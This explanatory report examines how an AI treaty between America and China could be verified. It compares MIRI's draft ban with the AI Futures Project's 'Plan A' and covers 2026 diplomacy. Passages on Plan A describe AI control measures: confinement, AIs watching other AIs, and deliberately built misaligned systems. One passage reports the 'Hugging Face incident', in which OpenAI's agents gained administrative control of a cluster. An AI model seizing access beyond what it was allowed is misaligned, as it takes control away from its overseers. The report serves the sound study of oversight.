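Features built into the chips could reveal the most. A chip might start only with approved software, or keep a log of its work that only inspectors can check. However, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. China would worry that Nvidia had given an American operator the keys to forge a clean log, and attackers have repeatedly broken the protections in existing chips. Older chips might also need replacing, whereas operators could add taps and sensors to existing machines.

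### Asking people and watching research

Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage can expose a project that no device is monitoring. They are also the main ways to learn about research that uses hardly any compute. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, since governments have used both before. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. For example, if each member of staff has a 1 percent chance of talking each year, a project with 500 staff has a 99 percent chance of a leak that year, while one with 50 has about a 40 percent chance.

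Progress in AI may make these methods less reliable. Once AI does most of the research, a hidden project would need fewer people, so fewer could reveal it. It would still need some people to install chips and supply power.

Larsen wants faster work on lie detectors, which could make interviews far more informative. With one, an inspector might ask every senior official whether a secret project exists. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detection. A government could, for example, use it to question its critics.

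Plan A would let AI companies keep their finished models to themselves but require them to publish the research that produced them. Inspectors could then compare a company's publications with its computing records. The rule couldn't force a secret laboratory to publish, and it would give that laboratory access to everyone else's research.

### What exists and what it would cost

| Method | What it can reveal | State in autumn 2026 | Main weakness |
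|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Who bought which chips | In use for export controls | Smuggling and resale |
| Inspections and satellite images | Large data centres and the chips in them | Possible now, inspections only with consent | Small, scattered sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Hidden projects and secret research | Possible now | Success depends on a few people |
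| Network taps with repeated calculations | Whether declared work is genuine | Prototypes | Could expose secrets |
| Power meters and other sensors | Extra work in a known data centre | Research | Nobody can yet predict normal use well enough |
| Features built into chips | A chip's location and its software | Basic versions are common | The verifier must trust the manufacturer |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the attached devices and the built-in features until research advances substantially. Estimates of how long that will take differ. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre work now but could after five years of serious effort. Alexander estimates one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology. Part of the gap may arise because Harack and colleagues want a system that protects military secrets, while Plan A could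 begin with crude off switches and improve them later.

Two companies describe their prototypes in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' calculations. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This is a stronger test than a company's own demonstration, but a rack is much smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

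Other components are less advanced. Inspectors might want to erase a rack's memory at regular intervals to stop it from slowly accumulating the results of secret training. In an early trial, a provable erasure took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, took over a million times as long as the calculation itself in a small experiment. They might still be practical if inspectors asked for proofs of only a tiny random sample of calculations.

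Money for this work comes from governments and private donors. Lucid's test team has public funding, Alexander says he recommended grants to organisations that develop monitoring technology, and Larsen's group is considering prizes for research on Plan A. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo stands to benefit from such support.

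The equipment would be cheap by industry standards. Rodriguez and Cox give an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. For a $50 billion site, the added cost would be $50 million to $500 million. These figures exclude the cost of slower service and the political drawbacks of letting foreign inspectors in.

### *AI 2040*'s estimate of a hidden project

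The AI Futures Project assumes that China will cheat as well as it can. According to Alexander, inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *AI 2040*, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives the secret project less than a 10 percent chance of success. To succeed, the secret project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough.

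A reader of Larsen's post quotes a more detailed estimate from the same project, which assumes that America implements its policies competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate gives an 80 percent chance that the most China could hide without giving America unambiguous evidence is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 percent of the roughly 200 million that *AI 2040* supposes the world has at the start of 2029.

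Alexander writes that America could be confident of locating 98.5 percent of China's chips, but an estimate about the world's chips doesn't support this. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, a hidden 1.5 percent of the world total would be 15 percent of China's. Comparing smuggled chips with the world total also makes the smuggling figures less alarming for Plan A. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate were a third of China's compute in 2025 but would be only about 0.3 percent of the world's in 2029.

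The decade comes from the shortage of compute. In Larsen's best guess, a project with a tenth of the compute goes through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly. If the same rule holds for larger gaps, a project with *k* times less compute is slower by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ *k*) ≈ *k*^0.78

A project with a hundredth of the compute would then be 36 times slower. If the explosion would take four months with all of the compute, the hidden project would need 12 years. But Larsen's 80 percent range for the factor of six is 3.5 to 8, which would make the hidden project 12 to 64 times slower, so it could need anywhere from 4 to 21 years. The estimate of more than a decade is as uncertain as the guess about how much research depends on compute.

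If the hidden share doubles, the project speeds up by a factor of 2^0.78, or about 1.7. A ten-year project would then take about 5.8 years, or between 5.3 and 6.9 years across Larsen's range.

Faster algorithms shorten the time just as much. If the hidden project's own work supplies a tenth of the necessary progress each year, the project takes ten years. If outside ideas supply another tenth each year, it takes five. If the project also doubles its share of chips and works correspondingly faster on borrowed ideas, the time falls to about 2.9 years. The date of the agreement also matters, because a project that begins when AI already does much of the research starts with better algorithms and its own AI researchers.

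Another objection to the under-10-percent figure, from a reader on the blog, is that China wins merely by slowing America down, even if its secret project fails. But America slows down because China signs the deal, whether or not China cheats, so the objection explains why China might sign without showing that a secret project adds anything. Discovery of the project could also restart a race in which America is ahead. The reader would be right if China expected no penalty for being caught.

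### How certain detection has to be

Arms agreements can usually tolerate small violations. The New START treaty limited America and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and ten hidden warheads beyond that would hardly have changed the balance. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. A single hidden project that produces an uncontrolled ASI would be a militarily significant violation by itself, and no one could respond afterwards.

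The chance of missing a violation also grows over the life of a treaty. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching each secret project and there are ten attempts, the chance that they miss at least one is about 40 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, they would need a 99.9 percent chance of catching each project. A detection rate that would satisfy most arms-control officials could be far too low if missing even one project is unacceptable.

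The best reply is that inspectors don't have to catch cheating immediately. Hiding chips breaks the agreement on the first day, but the project becomes dangerous only when it is close to building ASI. If it needs ten years, inspectors have ten years to find it. The table uses the times calculated above and assumes, for illustration, a 30 percent chance of discovery each year.

| Case | Time needed | Chance of staying hidden throughout | Yearly chance of discovery that would reduce this to 1% |
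|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10 years | 3% | 37% |
| Hidden share doubles | 5.8 years | 13% | 55% |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 5 years | 17% | 60% |
| Both | 2.9 years | 35% | 79% |

Inspections that almost always detect a ten-year project in time fail to do so for a three-year project more than a third of the time. Governments also need time to agree on the evidence and act. If that takes a year, the chance of finding the project too late rises to 4 percent for the ten-year project and about 51 percent for the three-year one.

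These numbers are based on the optimistic assumption that each year brings an independent chance of detection. Inspectors will probably overlook the same site again if they overlooked it last year. If there is a 10 percent chance that China has hidden its project too well for any existing method, more years of the same inspections can't reduce the risk below 10 percent. Inspectors would need new methods to reduce it further. In *AI 2040*, better lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without seeing its secrets have ruled out a covert project by 2040.

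Combining verification methods helps less when one evasion can defeat several of them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each missed a violation 30 percent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 0.1 percent of the time. But a country that moves its chips to an unknown site and staffs it with loyal people defeats several methods at once, partly because inspectors can't tap the network at a site they don't know about. If all six fail together in this way in 5 percent of cases, the combined failure rate is about 5 percent, however good the taps are.

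Inspectors could lower their threshold for raising an alarm, but they would then make more false accusations. If they wrongly accuse an innocent state in 5 percent of years, the chance of at least one false accusation within a decade is 40 percent. As the assurance game showed, a false accusation can start a race between states that were both complying. Collecting more kinds of evidence is therefore safer than lowering the threshold for the same evidence.

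### Algorithms, secrets and intent

Chip counts become less useful as algorithms improve, because a hidden project would need fewer chips to build ASI. A reader of Larsen's post points out that a human brain is sometimes said to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The median hidden project could perform more than a million times as many. By this rough comparison, it would already have enough hardware for ASI if its algorithms were as efficient as the brain.

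How long that lasts depends mainly on the algorithms. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 1,000 times as much compute as a hidden project has. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, the project can train the system after 6.3 years. If they cut it by a factor of ten, the wait is three years, and if a treaty slows the improvement to a factor of 1.5, the wait is 17 years. At the threefold rate, doubling the hidden chips saves less than eight months. Chips matter less here than in Larsen's estimate, which concerns research, because this calculation assumes the project uses methods that others have discovered.

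Alexander accepts that agreements without trust become impossible once a university laboratory can train a dangerous AI. Until then, according to a reply under Larsen's post, Plan A lets legal projects advance mostly by adding chips and limits the improvement of algorithms, because ideas, unlike chips, can spread to a secret project. The plan therefore depends on controlling research, the activity inspectors can observe least. Larsen lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if governments restricted large experiments. If researchers could make most of their discoveries on small machines, the limit on algorithms would be nearly impossible to enforce.

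Inspections can also expose secrets, which is why America rejects them in the failed talks described by the AI Futures Project. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where software would test sensitive material and release only the result. If the site's physical limits kept leaks to 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a one-megabyte description of a new training method would get out in a little over two hours. Inspectors could therefore probably examine a model without being able to steal it, but the side being inspected would still risk losing its best ideas. Under Plan A, companies would publish much of this research anyway, but that removes the worry only if America agrees to give up its advantage.

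Inspectors also learn little about intent from hardware. A state can obey every rule while building data centres that it plans to use for ASI the day it leaves the agreement. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, criticises Plan A for allowing so much legal compute, which he compares to dry tinder. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem by estimating breakout time from a country's stock of enriched uranium. AI inspectors could do the same with the number of chips and the quality of known algorithms, but they would overestimate breakout time if a state had secretly improved its algorithms.

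## Treaty designs and the ending each is built to prevent

A treaty's terms determine what inspectors can check, and those terms depend on which ending its drafters fear most. Two groups have written detailed terms. MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, would let AI improve slowly under joint supervision. Both start with a bargain between America and China and rely on counting chips.

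### What MIRI would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is based on the premise that an ASI built with anything like present methods would escape control, whether its builder was a democracy, a dictatorship or a careful company. The draft agreement therefore bans ASI development by every party, including America and China, which would run it. Military data centres might get less intrusive inspections, but the ban would still cover them.

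This goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI used as a model. That treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and four others have acquired them outside it. The world has survived this but might not survive one uncontrolled ASI. The draft would therefore also require parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries that stay out.

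MIRI's draft treaty defines ASI as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
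|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

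DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted compute to train. MIRI deliberately set the limit below what leading models use because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and exceeding that amount may be irreversible.

The limit on cluster size makes it slow for owners of unmonitored chips to reach the training limit. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 390 chips would reach it in a month, and MIRI is unsure whether inspectors could find even 1,000 chips. This risk is tolerable only because MIRI considers models at the training limit fairly harmless. A run a hundred times larger would need about 3,200 chips running for a year, which would be somewhat harder to hide.

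Countries would have 120 days to bring their clusters into declared facilities and would have to update their lists every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but would need permission to move them. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This would put the burden of proof on the operator, which makes sense if one missed project could be fatal.

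### Research, enforcement and the end of the halt

A limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match a present-day run at the 10²⁴ limit after about 4.2 years. A single discovery can also improve algorithms suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

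For this reason, MIRI would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Monitored training runs could use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars, and could get permission to exceed the normal limits.

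America and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The vetoes are realistic because neither country would let the other outvote it, but they could also protect a country that cheats. The council approves challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites), and Article III requires its members to agree, so on its face either country could block an inspection of its own territory. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a far more efficient algorithm, the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries accepted it. MIRI's partial remedy is for each country to keep gathering intelligence about the other.

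Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project. That might work against a small country. Sanctions would probably not stop a superpower that believed it was close to ASI, so the agreement would depend on threats of sabotage, much like the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose instead of a treaty.

The halt has no fixed length. MIRI suggests ending it when alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that their methods would work on an ASI, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. MIRI also wants strong controls on misuse. Because America and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits, the halt would continue by default. Either country could also prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety.

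MIRI wrote these terms for the models of 2025. It judged that running those models did not obviously speed up the creation of ASI, so the draft agreement concentrates on training. Once trained models can do much of the AI research, inspectors also have to check what the models are working on, which is much harder. A treaty signed today would start from stronger models and might already need that more intrusive inspection.

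### Plan A's terms

Plan A also warns about loss of control, but it raises a second concern about who would command an ASI that did obey. It predicts that any agreement will eventually break down. Its treaty therefore has to prevent two permanent endings and leave the world no worse off if the treaty collapses.

In *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all training of new models while they negotiated the deal. Training would then resume in data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human minds and use them to work on alignment.

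The ceiling is meant to prevent loss of control. Plan A proposes keeping AI weak enough for people to contain until they know how to align something stronger.

Publishing research addresses both fears. 80,000 Hours explains that companies would publish the designs, training methods and alignment techniques of their leading models, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices and look for hidden biases, such as loyalty to a company's owner. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this rule the plan's "beating heart", because governments would use what they learned from the research to decide how to regulate it.

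Wide diffusion protects against concentrated power. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels, so that none gained an overwhelming lead. Other nations would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules. Economic growth needs limits for the same reason. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, America would be nine times larger after a decade and could crush its rival. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries would cap growth at one doubling a year by trading compute permits.

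Diffusion is also the issue on which the two treaties conflict most directly. People who think nobody could control an ASI worry that more companies near the frontier mean more places where one could appear, while people who think an ASI might obey its owner worry that fewer companies mean fewer people in charge. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors nearly always raises the risk of disaster, which would count against Plan A if the ceiling failed.

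| Issue | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | No further progress | Progress under a rising ceiling | Can people contain AI at human level? |
| Algorithms | Restrict the research | Publish the research | Is openness or secrecy more dangerous? |
| Leading developers | None may go beyond the limits | Several, in different countries | Could an ASI serve its owner? |
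| Chips | Monitor them and, if necessary, limit production | Build many more, and destroy these if the deal fails | Is cheating or collapse the greater danger? |
| End of the restrictions | When alignment looks solved, perhaps after decades | Around 2040 in the scenario | How long can a treaty last? |

Because treaties are fragile, Plan A also proposes a drastic step. Around 2040, once governments are very certain that their AIs are aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear missiles. Humans would still make ordinary policy, but no leader could start a war or stage a coup, and peace would no longer depend on a treaty. If the governments were wrong about alignment, however, they would have handed over power voluntarily, as governments do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

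### Davidson's objection and the destruction of chips

Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A is that if companies keep building data centres during a slowdown, any later race will be faster. The longer the deal lasts, the more computing power there is for an intelligence explosion if the deal fails.

Larsen guesses that a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. If the same rule holds in the other direction, and the world has a hundred times as much compute when the deal collapses as it had at the start, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about ten days.

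The plan calls for destroying the chips that countries have added since the deal. 80,000 Hours describes kill switches that would let each country disable the other's new data centres, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Neither side could then use the gains of the slowdown in a race.

Countries would have to destroy almost all of their chips. If those in the example destroyed 90 percent, they would still have ten times the original amount, and the explosion would take two months. They would have to destroy 99 percent to get back to a year. Even that leaves out what researchers would have learned about algorithms in the meantime, which nobody can destroy and which they would have published under Plan A.

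Kill switches also create a new way to cheat. A country that secretly disabled the switches on its own chips could destroy its rival's chips and win the race at once. Inspectors would have to check the switches as carefully as they check the training. A false alarm could lead one side to trigger the switches, although losing a data centre is much easier to survive than a nuclear strike.

Some readers of Plan A would rather scrap most AI chips and the factories that make them. One of its authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a hidden project much more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter little alongside hundreds of millions of legal ones, but if the chip industry had been dismantled, those chips could run the most powerful AI project on Earth. Years of secret research might then bring that project close to ASI.

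Abundant legal compute therefore makes cheating less rewarding while the deal lasts but makes a race more dangerous after it fails. Davidson's objection matters more to someone who expects the deal to collapse, while someone who mainly fears secret projects has a reason to accept more legal chips. MIRI's compromise keeps existing chips available for present AI services and lets the Executive Council limit new production. MIRI concedes that if governments scrapped the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure.

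### Whether to publish the algorithms

Another objection is that limits on large data centres are not enough while researchers can communicate freely. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement warns that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wants penalties for sharing new methods and a ban on founding AI laboratories.

Defenders of Plan A reply that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that companies required to publish their discoveries would have less reason to look for them. The reader answers that much of AI's progress came from researchers who shared their ideas freely. Google published the transformer, for example, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

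The defenders' case is stronger if most discoveries require large experiments, which inspectors can see. One defender estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but the remaining 10 percent could still include the discovery that matters.

Regulators would also struggle to recognise a dangerous idea. One reader imagines an Indian company that publishes a way to make its AI more pleasant to use. The national regulator approves it, and academics then suspect that it also makes the AI more intelligent, although standard tests show no change. The American regulator receives their messages along with complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. MIRI's list of approved techniques would spare regulators some of these judgements by forbidding anything new in monitored runs, but it would also block harmless improvements.

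If governments restrict research and later find that they were too cautious, they will have lost time but can lift the restrictions, whereas they can't take back a dangerous method once they have published it. This difference favours MIRI's rule as long as a small group could plausibly build ASI from a published idea. If that is implausible, secrecy mostly protects the companies and governments that hold the best methods, and Plan A argues against trusting them with exclusive power.

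### A halt or a managed slowdown

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want to use the extra time for alignment research, but they disagree about whether stronger AI should help with it. MIRI's draft agreement calls reliance on automated alignment research an "irresponsible gamble". The first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Developers would also have to trust these systems already, or find a way to get honest work from systems they could not trust.

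Plan A relies on the second possibility, which researchers call AI control. In Alexander's account, companies would confine the systems to data centres where guards searched everyone who left and connections were so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. The companies would also deliberately build some misaligned systems to see what they did. Alexander accepts that none of this would hold a true superintelligence.

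In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrative control of a cluster in the company's own network, which shows how far present practice falls short of that standard. But OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the test, and companies under Plan A would have years to improve their security and less pressure to hurry. The incident therefore gives good reason to doubt that control would work today, but less reason to doubt that it could work in 2035.

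The systems would also have to give sound advice on questions whose answers nobody can easily check, including what an ASI ought to value. In a discussion of the plan, an AI Futures Project member who helped write it agreed that making AIs competent at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had treated the subject more carefully. The member replied that many people would have access to roughly human-level AI for many years and would hopefully make progress.

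Richard Ngo accuses Plan A of selective optimism, meaning that it assumes success where it needs it and ordinary failure elsewhere. The charge has some force when the plan is compared with a halt. Plan A is skeptical of a shutdown partly because treaties break down, but its own treaty would have to survive an economic upheaval that, according to Rodriguez and Cox, leaves only 8 percent of Americans with jobs by 2036–37. Governments that could manage that upheaval might also be able to maintain a halt.

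Plan A replies that it is open about assuming a wise American government. That is a fair defence of a recommendation, but it does not show that the plan would do better than a halt run by an equally wise government. Plan A's better argument is that cheaper chips and better algorithms would weaken a halt however well governments behaved. MIRI's research restrictions and production limits are meant to slow that process, and Plan A argues that stopping it would require too much coercion.

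MIRI concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it prepares for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and leaders could end a long halt early if the problem proved easy. Plan A's pause can also be extended. The treaties differ more in what they would leave in the world's data centres if they failed before anyone had solved alignment. A halt would leave roughly the systems that existed when it began, while Plan A would leave millions or billions of copies of AI at the level of human genius, together with whatever safety research they had produced.

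One contributor to Plan A prefers a middle course that leaves research fairly free but keeps chips scarce, which might gain 15 to 30 years. This avoids policing ideas and leaves fewer chips that could fuel a rapid advance, but scarcity also makes hidden chips more valuable, a concern Plan A raises.

### The case against either treaty

The most obvious drawback is the benefit the world would forgo. MIRI answers that people could keep using present AI services and developing narrow systems. Rodriguez and Cox argue that even AI frozen at today's level would, over about twenty years, change the world as much as the internet did. Alexander goes further, claiming that Plan A's supervised AI would cure cancer by 2035 and that the slow path would therefore be faster than most optimists now expect.

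These answers depend on different assumptions. The claim about present AI could be true even if progress were about to stall. Alexander's promise requires AI to become extraordinarily powerful within a decade, and he admits he is wrong about everything if AI would otherwise bring only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. In that case, a treaty would delay useful technology to prevent a disaster that was not close.

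A treaty would also give governments more power over research. Under MIRI's draft, officials would track chips, read training code and question scientists about their work. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse these powers, and suggests narrow legal authority and international oversight as safeguards. It argues that the alternative is worse, because an aligned ASI could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is strong for anyone who expects ASI soon, but weaker for anyone who doesn't, because they would be accepting definite surveillance to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

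America would lose its lead, or at least the chance to use it. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A partly because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but that tie would be a big sacrifice for Washington. MIRI acknowledges this drawback but argues that winning a race to an uncontrollable system has no value. An American official who thinks ASI would be controllable has no reason to accept that argument, so the dispute about the lead depends on the dispute about whether ASI can be controlled.

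Companies and investors would lose money too. MIRI suggests the American government could take chips by eminent domain, which requires fair compensation. Most owners of large data centres would keep their property and lose only some of its uses.

Weak enforcement is the hardest problem for both treaties. A deal that covered only America and China would last until the next country caught up, which MIRI thinks would probably take a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to bring in almost everyone else. They could offer chips, security and access to AI services to countries that joined, and impose sanctions on those that refused. They would have considerable leverage while they and their partners controlled the supply of chips, but they would be asking the rest of the world to accept rules that two rivals can veto.

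A strong suspicion of a violation could also end the agreement, even if no violation had occurred. MIRI foresees that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building ASI themselves. MIRI would therefore build the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. This would give governments time to test the inspections, but AI companies would be free to advance during the early stages.

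### Where governments stand

Public pressure to restrain AI development has grown. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November about losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

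Diplomacy between America and China has moved more slowly. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. In September, both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another round of talks by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

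The American name for these talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while the Chinese statement refers to AI. Neither statement commits anyone to limiting ASI development.

The incident channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one government might alert the other when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which to share. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted such a channel. It would help governments respond to an AI that had already escaped control, whereas MIRI's draft and Plan A are meant to prevent a dangerous one from being built.

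Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The main result he announced afterwards was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

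This understanding is much weaker than a treaty. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which military actions count as major. The rule also doesn't address uncontrolled superintelligence, because a company could train a system that nobody can control even if a general approved every strike.

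The United States mostly opposes a slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", the opposite of MIRI's premise. Bessent said that America must stay ahead and that its leading laboratories are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

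Trump has left some room for rules. Frudd also reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and working with Xi on moderate safety regulations, provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Common standards for testing models might meet that condition, but a halt to frontier training almost certainly would not. Plan A would probably fail it too, unless Trump believed that the promised rapid growth would follow.

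Both governments continue to prepare for competition. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those rented in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial from Hong Kong, describes two emerging blocs. The American-led Pax Silica, with 26 signatories, aims to secure the supply of chips and materials. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, mostly from the Global South. Either treaty would require the rival blocs to share records of who owns which chips.

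Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited agreement may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on, according to VOA. The United States wants to protect its advantage, and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.
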